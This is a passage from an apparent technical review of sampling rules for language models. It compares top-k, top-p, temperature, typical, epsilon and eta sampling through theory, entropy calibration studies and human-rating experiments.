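Truncation did help the GPT-2 models he tested. MAUVE is an automatic score, with a maximum of 1, for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. Top-p raised the smallest model's score from 0.59 under pure sampling to 0.87, and the largest model's from 0.88 to 0.94, so the better model gained much less.

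However, the uniform part must be small. If it held 1 per cent of the probability, top-p at 0.99 would remove mostly smoothing, and people would almost never use a token it forbids. Garcés Arias and colleagues found otherwise. Hewitt also assumes that a model smooths less where many words are possible, an assumption he himself calls tenuous.

### The softmax bottleneck

Part of the error may come from the model's final step, which computes each token's logit by multiplying a list of numbers representing the text so far by a list representing that token. In GPT-2 models, each list has roughly a thousand numbers, but the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model can't produce most of the possible probability distributions over those tokens. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

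*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses an example model with three tokens that represents each token, and the text so far, as a single number. The numbers for tokens A, B and C are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. If the number for the text so far is 2.55, the model multiplies each token's number by 2.55, and the softmax of the results gives A a probability of 0.33, B 0.50 and C 0.17.

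Suppose that in this context people write B 70 per cent of the time, C 30 per cent of the time, and never A. The distribution above still has the lowest log loss of any that this model can produce. A's number lies between those of B and C, so any setting that makes both likely makes A likely too. The model gives a third of the probability to a token that people never write here, and more training wouldn't fix this.

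Truncation can't fix this cleanly either. A is more probable than C, so truncating A also removes C, which people do write.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that a probability threshold can exclude every token whose true probability is zero, provided the model never gives a token less than a fraction f of its true probability. Tokens with nonzero true probability then receive at least f of the model's probability in total, which leaves at most 1 − f for the rest. Keeping only tokens with a model probability above 1 − f therefore excludes the rest.

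In the example, the model gives C a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.30, so f is 0.57 and the safe threshold is 0.43. Only B is above it. The story opening has 100 equally likely tokens, so any threshold above 0.01 would remove them all, and the guarantee would be useful only if the model were within 1 per cent of the truth. Top-k and top-p set their thresholds without using f. The theorem shows how cutting the tail can exclude nonsense, but not that p = 0.9 does.

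It is less clear how much of the error in real models comes from the bottleneck. GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score rose as Finlayson and colleagues' sampling rule took more of the bottleneck's structure into account. But *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted the best approximation possible with a bottleneck the size of a model's and no other restriction. This approximation could match the observed next-token frequencies in the sample better than the model did, so some of the error must have another source. Whether this would hold for a larger sample is an open question.

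The bottleneck also does little harm to the top of the distribution. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that, with lists of two or more numbers, a model can still represent the most likely token and its probability as precisely as needed, so in theory the bottleneck doesn't make greedy decoding worse.

### Entropy calibration

The three accounts concern a single step, where the context is usually human text. In generation, the model's own errors enter the context as well. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a test for the result. A model passes if

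entropy of its own text = its log loss on human text

with both measured per token. Log loss is the average surprisal of what people actually wrote. A model whose entropy is higher than its log loss writes text that is, by its own measure, more surprising than human text.

None of the four models tested passed. GPT-2's log loss on human text, expressed as perplexity, was 23.7, but the entropy of its own long passages was 61.2. This means that its own passages were as hard for it to predict as a choice among 61 equally likely words, compared with about 24 for human text.

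Good predictions at each step don't prevent this. Braverman and colleagues imagine a model that predicts human text perfectly except that, at each of T steps, it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random words. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this adds only about 0.0014 bits per token to the log loss. Yet 63 per cent of the texts the model generates contain the switch, and on average 37 per cent of their tokens are random.

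They also prove a general limit. If ε is the average amount by which a model's log loss exceeds the best possible, T is the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary, then, for a lightly smoothed version of the model,

| log loss − entropy | ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) / T)

where the logarithms are natural ones. Once ε reaches 1/T, the right-hand side is larger than log M, the highest entropy possible, so the formula guarantees nothing. Longer texts need better models to keep the same assurance. Ahmed and Singh, who restate the limit, also conclude that a low log loss may give little control over long texts in the worst case.

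### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models solve the problem, using the 19 base models mentioned earlier. These have about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written article, story or program and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. It did this 5,000 times for each kind of text.

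The entropy of the models' own text rose throughout a passage, while the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Entropy rose more slowly in larger models when they wrote programs, but model size made almost no difference for articles and stories.

To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law in which the calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference. To cut the error to a tenth, a model must be 10 billion times larger if the exponent is −0.1, and about 1,000 times larger if it is −0.33.

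| Text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions come from a deliberately crude model of how text goes wrong. The model is trained only by counting m tokens, drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by sampling tokens in proportion to their counts. If it samples a token that appeared exactly once in training, the text goes wrong and every later token has a higher entropy.

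Let q be the chance of drawing such a token. If 40 of 1,000 training tokens occurred only once, q is 4 per cent. Early in a text, the chance of having derailed grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens so far, so the average entropy rises in a straight line:

entropy at step t ≈ H₀ + q × t × C

H₀ is the entropy of a healthy text, and C is how much the entropy increases after the text derails. The entropy therefore rises with length even though q is the same at every step.

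More training data reduces q only slowly. For large m, q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Words in ordinary prose have an α close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. However much text the model has counted, new rare words keep appearing, and they make up nearly as much of the total as before. Program code had an α of about 1.5, so eight times as much data halves q.

The match between predicted and measured exponents is encouraging, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to confirm the explanation. Real models also use context, which the counting model ignores. The newer model families did somewhat better on prose than the older ones. With an exponent of −0.13, a model 100 times larger has a little over half the error. The researchers suspect that developers now train on better and less varied text, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check.

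### Turning up the temperature

Chatbots write long, coherent answers even with little truncation, partly because instruction tuning also lowers entropy. For these models, the case for truncation depends heavily on the temperature.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* tested 13 instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions that require written reasoning. Without truncation, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. They lost accuracy because they gave no answer or wrote until they reached the length limit, not because they gave more wrong answers. At 1.3, the best truncation rule brought these six models back to within six points of their accuracy at 0.7.

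On models that tolerated the change, no truncation rule reliably improved on pure sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, the range where most defaults lie. The largest gain was 3.3 points. Each question had one correct answer, so the result may not apply to story writing.

Temperature matters so much because raising it enlarges the tail. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, one token has a probability of 98 per cent and 50,000 others share the remaining 2 per cent equally. At a temperature of 1.3, the others share 38 per cent, and at 2 they share 97 per cent.

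Top-p doesn't help if the software applies it after the temperature. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B on a science-fiction story. At one step, top-p at 0.9 kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2.

Roush and colleagues also had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model repair faults in real software, a task that can take hundreds of commands. At a temperature of 1, it fixed 46 per cent of 50 faults under both pure sampling and top-p. At 1.5, it fixed none under either, but it still fixed 48 per cent under a rule that kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. They attribute the failures at 1.5 to small sampling errors that accumulate until the model can't recover.

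### Above and below the human level

The information-content argument depends most on whether sampled text is more or less surprising than human writing. Sampling from a base model's whole distribution produces text that is too surprising, while strict truncation makes it too predictable. Critics of top-k and top-p are right that truncation removes surprisal, but some of the surprisal it removes from a base model's text is absent from human writing.

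Cao and colleagues show Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, sorted by entropy. They found that low-entropy passages either repeat themselves or copy the training text. One is a numbered list of tropical storms and hurricanes, and another, at 0.1 bits per token, describes an episode of *The Office*. Passages at about 3.7 bits read like ordinary encyclopedia prose. At 7.3 bits, one recommends "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups", and at 11 bits the text is a jumble of symbols. MAUVE scores also fell when the entropy was too high or too low.

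The temperature that brings the average information content back to the human level was similar for models of different sizes, which may be why people use similar sampling settings on large and small models. But the error grows with length, so a fixed setting that gives a 1,000-token text the right average could make its opening too predictable and leave its ending too surprising.

The correction, lowering the temperature, also raised the log loss, which supports the critics. Cao and colleagues use log loss on human text to measure diversity, since a model can reach a low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write. The models therefore covered human writing less well as their own text became more coherent.

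### Calibration without a loss of variety

In principle, a model could avoid this trade-off. Braverman and colleagues proved that temperature can calibrate a model without raising its log loss if it adjusts the probability of each complete text, rather than each token, and rescales over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, too many for any computer to rescale over.

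Cao and colleagues found a version that works one token at a time. It multiplies two factors and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

P′(v) ∝ P(v)^(1 + α) × 2^(−α × F(v))

F(v) is the future entropy, the expected entropy in bits of the rest of the text if v comes next. α, which is unrelated to the exponent for rare tokens, controls how strong the adjustment is.

In the milk example, *saucer* and *sink* both have a probability of 0.05, so top-p treats them alike except when breaking ties. Suppose the rest of the text would have an entropy of 100 bits after *saucer* and 104 after *sink*. With α at 0.5, the adjustment makes *saucer* four times as likely as *sink*. An improbable word can therefore remain available if the text after it is predictable.

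High future entropy isn't always a fault, since an apt word can have many good continuations. The procedure reduces the risk of penalising such words by choosing α at each step to minimise the log loss on human text. By the theorem, the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's, and its entropy is close to its log loss if the estimates of future entropy are accurate.

Producing those estimates is impractical because the procedure needs a separate predictor for every token at every position. A 1,000-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 50 million predictors, and the developer would have to sample many continuations to train each one.

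Braverman and colleagues tried a version that looks only one token ahead, which takes less computation. On an LSTM, an older type of neural network, it lowered the perplexity of the generated text by almost 20 points. The exact form still has to compute the model's next prediction for every candidate token before choosing one.

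## How do readers rate the trade-off between variety and quality?

Truncating a base model's distribution, or lowering its temperature, makes its text more coherent and less varied. Readers can judge whether a passage is coherent, but they can't tell from it what the model would never write. Researchers therefore need to measure quality and variety separately, and their results depend heavily on the measures they choose.

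### Measuring quality and variety

Researchers usually measure quality by averaging people's ratings of a set of texts. Variety can mean two things. The diversity score used in the detection studies falls when a single text repeats itself, while the entropy of a decoding rule's output measures how many different texts the rule could produce from the same prompt. A program that always returned the same well-written story would get a high diversity score but have an entropy of zero.

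Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, combine ratings and entropy in one formula:

G = Q + λ × H

Q is the average rating of a sampling rule's texts, H is the entropy of its output, and λ is how much variety matters for the task. For machine translation, λ is close to zero, because a user wants one accurate translation. It is higher for conversation, because "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to many remarks, but a chatbot that always gave it would be dull to talk to.

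Suppose we score each sampling rule by adding λ times its entropy to its average rating. One rule has an average rating of 3.8 and an entropy of 60 bits, and another has 3.4 and 100 bits. With λ at 0.005, the first rule scores higher, 4.1 to 3.9. With λ at 0.02, the second scores higher, 5.4 to 5.0. We can't tell which rule is better from ratings alone, because they don't determine λ.

Reader ratings can also mislead about which sampling rule is better. With GPT-2 Large, top-k at k = 40 gives text with 2.8 bits per token, while top-p at p = 0.95 gives 3.7. If readers preferred the top-k text, the reason might be only that k = 40 is the stricter setting, and a stricter top-p might do just as well. Zhang's team therefore compared the rules at equal entropy.

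Nonsense raises entropy just as meaningful variety does, so with a large enough λ, random noise would get the best score.

### Comparing rules at equal entropy

Zhang's team prompted GPT-2 Large, which they report has 774 million parameters, with the first 20 words of each of 48 news articles. They tested temperature, top-k, top-p and a new sampling rule of their own at five settings each. For every prompt and setting, they drew ten 30-token continuations, or 9,600 in all.

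Paid online workers who had passed a qualifying test saw five continuations of a prompt at a time and labelled each on a five-step scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The researchers then compared the labels in pairs, giving the better text +1 and the worse one −1, or both 0 for a tie. This produced more than 38,000 ratings, but that count includes each pair twice, and the ratings all come from about 9,650 labels (1,930 screens of five texts).

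For every sampling rule, ratings fell as entropy rose. Pure sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. At equal entropy, temperature, top-k and top-p were rated about the same except at low entropy, where top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. The choice among the three therefore matters mainly when quality is more important than variety, and top-p is then the best.

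The three rules agree at high entropy partly because of how they work. Top-p at 1, top-k with k equal to the vocabulary size, and a temperature of 1 all give pure sampling, so the rules must converge as their settings approach these values.

The workers often disagreed. Their agreement on the pairs was 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when two separate groups of workers judged the same set of screens, both preferred top-p to top-k and temperature, and both strongly disliked pure sampling. The average preferences are therefore more reliable than any single judgement. They apply to passages of about two sentences, which leave a text little room to drift off topic or start repeating itself.

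### The likelihood trap

Zhang's team also asked 146 workers to rate 100 sentences that ranged from very improbable to very probable under the model. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of −58.09 and then fell. The team called this the likelihood trap, because a search for the most probable text goes past the text that people rated highest.

One prompt was a complaint that a company had changed its phone menu to push callers towards email, and it ended mid-sentence at "you can still get a live". A continuation with a log-probability of −23 copied the prompt almost word for word. Another, at −86, continued the complaint sensibly, while a third, at −229, was a string of invented names and fragments of email addresses.

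For a 30-token text, the turning point works out to 2.8 bits per token. That matches the value Holtzman's team measured for top-k sampling with k = 40 and is below their 3.6 bits for human web text. The comparison is rough because the prompts and lengths differed, but it suggests that readers like model text best when it is more predictable than human writing.

This favours truncation, but it doesn't mean that readers dislike surprising words, because the model's less probable continuations contained more mistakes. A person's unexpected word can affect a reader very differently from a model's word with the same surprisal.

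### Choosing among whole texts

If more probable text is better only up to a point, a sampling rule could aim for that point directly. Zhang's team built such a rule, called selective sampling, which applies temperature to the probability of a whole text instead of to each token.

Applying temperature at each step, as is usual, can give different results from applying it to whole texts. Suppose a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. Ordinary temperature, at any value, leaves A and B equally likely at the first step. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts squares the four probabilities and rescales them. This raises the probability of A to 0.58, because the most probable text starts with A.

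Rescaling over every possible text is impossible, so the team's program draws a complete text by pure sampling and then decides whether to keep it. It rejects any text with a log-probability above −58.09, to avoid the likelihood trap. Below that limit, the more probable a text is, the more likely the program is to keep it. At a temperature of 0.5, it would keep a text at −60 about 15 per cent of the time, and a text at −74 about once in 8 million draws.

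Raters liked selective sampling less than every other rule at comparable entropy. One cause may be its fixed cutoff. For some prompts almost no samples exceeded it, but for others it removed nearly half the samples, leaving only the worse ones.

In a further test, the team paired texts from an ordinary rule with pure samples that had the same total probability, so that neither was more surprising overall. Raters still clearly preferred the texts written at a temperature of 0.7, but the results for the other settings were less clear. The team suggests that rules which work one token at a time favour texts in which every token is fairly probable, while a pure sample can reach the same total with many very probable words and one absurd one. If this is right, readers care less about how much information a text contains than about how it is spread, which fits the theory that speakers avoid peaks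 in surprisal.

### Combining ratings with probabilities

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, instead measured how closely a model's output as a whole matches human writing. Their score, HUSE, is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell the two apart. HUSE is 1 when the classifier can only guess, because it is then wrong half the time, and 0 when the classifier makes no errors.

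Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proved that the best possible classifier for telling model text from human text needs only two numbers about a text: how probable it is under the model, and how probable it is among human texts. The model supplies the first. To estimate the second, they asked 20 online workers to rate how typical each sentence seemed and averaged the ratings. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences occurred.

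The model's probabilities reveal a lack of variety that readers can't notice. In the story-opening example with 100 equally likely tokens, a program might always pick the same one. A reader who sees one opening at a time can only guess whether a person or the program chose it, so the program scores 1 on ratings alone. But the program gives zero probability to the other 99 openings, which people choose 99% of the time. A classifier that uses these probabilities is wrong only when a person picks the program's favourite, so HUSE is 0.01.

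Hashimoto and colleagues split HUSE into a quality score, based on the ratings alone, and a diversity score, which equals 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score. They tested models that wrote headlines for news stories, replies to Reddit comments and last sentences for short stories.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
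| Replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the model's headlines and replies look almost human to readers, but it lowered the overall score in both tasks because so much variety disappeared. When the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president and general manager, a person wrote the headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The model wrote a plainer one about the sacking, and raters gave each headline 4.3. But at a temperature of 0.7 the model was extremely unlikely to produce the human version, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to the two jobs. Critics of truncation worry about this kind of loss, which was not visible in readers' ratings of the model's own headline.

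### HUSE scores for top-k and top-p

Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE to compare decoding rules on GPT-2 Large, collecting 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per rule. At first, top-k and top-p scored almost zero, although readers favoured their text. Most human passages contain several tokens that truncation excludes, so the truncated model gave those passages zero probability, and HUSE's classifier could immediately identify them as human.

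To get usable scores, the team blended a tenth of the full distribution back in:

P″(v) = 0.9 × P′(v) + 0.1 × P(v)

Here P′ is the truncated distribution and P the original one. Each forbidden token returns with a tenth of its original probability.

| Rule | HUSE | Classifier's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Pure sampling | 0.67 | 34 |
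| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 0.79 | 40 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.94 | 47 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.97 | 49 |

Top-p at 0.95 came close to a perfect match, and loose top-k scored only slightly worse. Top-k at 40 did far worse than pure sampling. Taken at face value, the scores are evidence for loose truncation and against tight truncation, as were the team's perplexity figures.

However, the scores for top-k and top-p are for the blend. Top-p as people actually use it scored near zero. That score is harsh, because readers wouldn't notice that a single adverb was missing, but it follows from the strictest form of the information-content argument.

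A high HUSE score doesn't prove that model text matches human text either. Readers' ratings only approximate how often people write a text, so a better classifier may distinguish the two where this one can't. In the detection study by Ippolito's team, a BERT classifier correctly identified 81 per cent of GPT-2 Large passages sampled at p = 0.96. Its error rate of 19 per cent corresponds to 0.38 on the HUSE scale, far below 0.97.

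HUSE also treats human writing as the ideal. Zhang and colleagues object that people make mistakes which a perfect model wouldn't imitate. If a model wrote better than people do, their own formula would give it a higher score, while HUSE would give it a lower one because its text could be told apart from human writing.

### Does quality peak at the expected amount of information?

In *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, Meister and colleagues used readers' ratings to test their proposal that good text carries about as much information as the entropy predicts. GPT-2 Medium, further trained on the Reddit stories that Fan's team collected, wrote stories from prompts, and BART summarised news articles. They estimated the entropy for each prompt or article from 100 pure samples.

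The study compared text generated by pure sampling, top-k at 30, top-p at 0.85, greedy decoding and several rules that search for probable text. For each rule and task, five people rated 200 texts from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy. They also rated human-written versions without being told which these were. The human story ranked first 47 per cent of the time and tied for first another 16 per cent.

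The human stories and the best-rated machine stories had an information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated machine stories had far less. The human text and the three highest-rated texts for each prompt fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than pure samples did. Texts inside that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. Both differences were statistically significant.

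The study offers little evidence about texts that carry too much information, because fewer than 5 per cent of the rated texts were above the range. Nearly every text outside the range was too predictable, and many came from greedy decoding or beam search, which readers dislike for their repetition. The study therefore supports the critics' claim that text can carry too little information. The best evidence that text can carry too much is the low ratings that Zhang's team found for pure sampling.

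Ratings also peaked at different points in the two studies. In Zhang's experiment, fewer than one pure sample in 200 was as probable as text at the peak, so the best-rated texts had much lower information content than the model's entropy. In the experiment by Meister's team, the information content of the best-rated texts was close to the entropy. Extra training on stories may explain some of the difference, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can produce more surprising text without losing quality.

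### Ratings of newer models

Later studies of newer open models mostly confirm that readers dislike both extremes. For *Decoding Decoded* (2024), Garces Arias, Li and colleagues asked five native English speakers to rank 39 continuations of each of three prompts, one each from fiction, news and Wikipedia. Scores ranged from 2.5 (worst) to 97.5 (best). Text sampled from Mistral 7B with top-p at 0.95 was among the five best in all three genres, scoring 92.5 or higher. Top-k at 50 was among the best for news and Wikipedia, as were moderate settings of contrastive search, which penalises repetition. Wide beam search and the most extreme contrastive search settings came last.

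Three prompts are too few to rank the sampling rules precisely. The study also left out models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use.

The ratings in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* cover more prompts and a later model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two of its authors rated one human and five machine continuations of each of 50 news and Wikipedia openings, without knowing which was which.

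| Text | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.26 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 2.69 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 2.54 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 2.42 |
| Contrastive search | 2.30 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 2.00 |

The sampling rules rank in the same order as in Zhang's experiment at low entropy, but the gaps are small. Garcés Arias (2026) re-examined these ratings in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* and found that the two raters differed by 0.82 points on average, more than five times the gap between top-p and top-k. Text length may also have affected the ratings, since the top-p texts ran from 11 to 266 tokens and the human ones from 129 to 898.

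The same analysis compared the ratings with two automatic scores, one for repetition and one for average surprisal, or how unpredictable a text was to a separate language model. Less repetitive texts had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.56 for one rater and 0.28 for the other. More predictable texts had slightly lower ratings, but this relationship was much weaker, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.05. These readers were evidently reacting to repetition, and average surprisal was a poor guide to whether they would like a text.

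Automatic scores are a poor substitute for readers' ratings here. Top-p ranked last of the five sampling rules on MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with human ones, although readers ranked it first. MAUVE may be unreliable with only 50 texts per rule.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared decoding methods by three automatic scores on the collection of 1.86 million texts later used to study detection. They counted one method as better than another only if no score contradicted this. Combining six models with 59 settings gave 354 methods, and only a very small share of the pairs had a clear winner. Even the four methods that came top in a separate ranking could not be ordered. This is partly because two of the scores reward predictable text and the third penalises repetition, while the settings that make text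 more predictable usually make it more repetitive too.

The team also combined the three scores into one and gave an example of what the combined score misses. GPT-2 XL continued the article about an army officer that had led one model to list battalion after battalion. In its version, he went to a US Army headquarters in Kansas. In the human text, he became Director of Operations and Intelligence. The invented career scored 86.7 and the human text 87.3.

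Researchers have also tested newer decoding rules with readers. *GUARD* (2025), for example, reports that evaluators preferred its rule to the alternatives for both coherence and fluency.

### Stories, summaries and translations

The case for variety is strongest for stories and weakest for summaries and translations, where the source text already fixes most of the content.

Hashimoto's team found that a headline-writing model lost most of its variety at a temperature of 0.7, but people rated its headlines nearly as good as human-written ones. An editor who needs one headline would accept that trade-off, but a website that used the model for thousands might not, because its regular readers would start to notice the sameness.

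When a model used pure sampling to end a story, readers could almost always tell its sentence from a person's. Stories allow a lot of freedom, which makes variety valuable but also gives a weak model more chances to go wrong. The test used an older model, which may have exaggerated the problem.

Meister and colleagues found that the best-rated summaries, like the best-rated stories, tended to have an information content near the model's entropy. That entropy is lower for summaries because fewer continuations are acceptable.

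Even machine translation has a likelihood trap. Widening the beam in beam search improves translations only up to a point, and models often assign the highest probability to an empty translation.

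## Can a sampling rule keep the informative words and drop the nonsense?

Researchers have proposed many replacements for top-k and top-p, but nearly all of them still use only the next-token probabilities. In the milk example, such a rule treats *saucer* and *sink* the same because they are equally probable, even if one leads to a good sentence and the other to nonsense. It can only move the cutoff to exclude fewer good words while still excluding as many bad ones.

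### Distance from the entropy

Locally typical sampling applies the idea that a natural word carries about as much information as a reader expects at that point. At each step, it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It keeps tokens in that order until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, τ, and then rescales those probabilities.

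In the milk example, the entropy is 2.06 bits. The information content of *bowl* differs from it by 0.26 bits, *glass* by 1.06, *cup* and *jug* by 1.26 each, and *saucer* and *sink* by 2.26 each. With τ = 0.9, the rule keeps *bowl*, *glass*, *cup* and *jug*, the same four tokens as top-p at 0.9. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only *bowl*, so the model can't write *glass* even though *glass* has a probability of 0.5.

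The two rules usually agree at high settings because surprisal is never negative. A token's surprisal can be below the entropy by at most the entropy itself, but it can be above it by any amount. A token whose surprisal is more than twice the entropy is therefore always further from the entropy than the most probable token is, so the rule that ranks tokens by this distance drops it before the most probable token.

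Meister and colleagues tested the rule on stories from GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the Reddit collection, and on news summaries from BART. For each rule, five people rated each of 200 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The team also measured how repetitive the texts were.

| Text | Story rating | Story repetition | Summary rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.12 | 0.28 | 4.31 |
| Pure sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 4.29 |
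| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 4.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.30 | 4.26 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.30 | 4.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 4.32 |
| Beam search, width 5 | not tested | not tested | 4.35 |

With standard errors of 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, the ratings hardly distinguish the sampling rules. They don't distinguish pure sampling from human writing either, even though one pure sample contained the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle". The raters were probably too lenient for their scores to give a reliable ranking.

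The evidence on repetition is better. Most values of τ produced stories about as repetitive as human ones, while many values of k and p produced more repetitive stories. But τ = 0.2, the setting with the highest story rating, had the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78 compared with 0.95 for top-p. MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so its score may fall when common words are missing, even if a reader of one story wouldn't notice.

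### A minimum probability

If Hewitt is right about smoothing, people use any word whose probability is well above the thin layer of noise in the tail. His simplest rule, epsilon-sampling, keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed floor ε, such as 0.0003. After "My name", it keeps *was*, which top-p at 0.95 removes.

A fixed floor fails when the choice is very open. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/ε tokens can be above ε, and a floor of 0.0003 never admits more than 3,333. After "The", top-p with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand. Eta-sampling therefore lowers the floor as the entropy rises:

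η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

Here H is the entropy measured with natural logarithms, so e^(−H) is 1 divided by the perplexity. Hewitt suggests thinking of ε as about 0.0009, which makes √ε 0.03. The floor then stays at 0.0009 until the perplexity passes 33, and falls as the perplexity rises further. If 10,000 tokens each had a probability of 0.0001, a fixed floor of 0.0009 would remove all of them, but eta-sampling would lower its floor to 0.000003 and keep them all.

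A low probability floor also allows wrong answers. After "The capital of France is", the 80 wrong capitals have a probability of 0.001 each, so they all pass a floor of 0.0009. The model then names one of them 8 per cent of the time. Hewitt found the same weakness with GPT-2 Large. When a prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital for the next country, while both of his rules also allowed words that broke the pattern.

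The rules scored almost the same on MAUVE. For GPT-2 XL, top-p scored 0.944, eta-sampling 0.942, epsilon-sampling 0.941 and typical sampling 0.939. Readers modestly preferred eta-sampling to top-p. They saw the first 35 tokens of a document at least 900 tokens long and two possible 70-token endings, and chose the ending more likely to come from the same document. They chose eta-sampling in 159 of 294 comparisons and top-p in 118, with 17 ties, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In a smaller test, readers preferred human-written endings to both.

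Probability floors also helped GPT-2 stop repeating itself. Hewitt took the opening words of 101 Wikipedia biographies and added five more copies of the last three tokens to each. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 56 per cent of its continuations with typical sampling, 47 per cent with top-p, 26 per cent with eta-sampling and 23 per cent with epsilon-sampling. A low floor keeps every alternative above it available as the next token, so the model gets stuck repeating less easily than under top-p.

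### Which rules forbid the fewest human words?

Garcés Arias and colleagues applied these rules to their human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, using the same five open models. The table shows the average number of tokens each rule kept, their combined probability, and the share of human-written tokens the rule would have excluded.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Probability kept (%) | Human tokens excluded (%) |
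|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 92 | 8.8 |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 91 | 92 | 8.8 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 89 | 95 | 5.3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 91 | 96 | 4.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 96 | 4.7 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 212 | 96 | 4.7 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 8 | 46 | 54.9 |

Epsilon-sampling excludes roughly half as many human-chosen tokens as top-p at 0.9, while keeping a set of candidate tokens of about the same size. If exclusions were independent, it could produce 42 per cent of 20-token human sentences, compared with 16 per cent for top-p.

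Most of the gain comes from keeping more probability, since every rule's exclusion rate is close to the share of probability it removes. Top-p with p = 0.95 can keep as much probability as epsilon-sampling, but it needs 211 tokens instead of 91. Because a probability floor keeps the same probability with fewer tokens, it should also include less nonsense if the tail contains a small amount of it.

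After "My name", top-p might exclude three good words with a probability of 0.01 each, while in a very open context it might need 300 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each to reach its threshold. Adding the three words and dropping the 300 tokens keeps the same total probability across the two contexts with 297 fewer tokens. A fixed probability floor of 0.0003 makes this exchange. For the same average number of tokens, no rule can keep more probability than a floor, because any other rule must somewhere keep a token that is less probable than one it drops elsewhere.

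Garcés Arias and colleagues instead attribute the gain to floors keeping more tokens where the distribution is flat. That explains the gain over top-k but not over top-p, which also keeps more tokens there. Hewitt's measurements on GPT-2 XL also count against this explanation, because top-p cut most severely where the distribution was peaked and epsilon-sampling where it was flat. The gain over top-p therefore probably comes mainly from positions like "My name", where a few extra tokens recover a lot of probability.

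Typical sampling does not help keep informative words because it adds the most surprising tokens last and, like top-p, stops when the total probability reaches a fixed threshold, τ. Those surprising tokens are the words that people use and top-p excludes. At τ = 0.2, typical sampling excludes even more of the words people use than greedy decoding, which excludes about half. An information-based rule can therefore make the loss of informative words worse if it penalizes high information.

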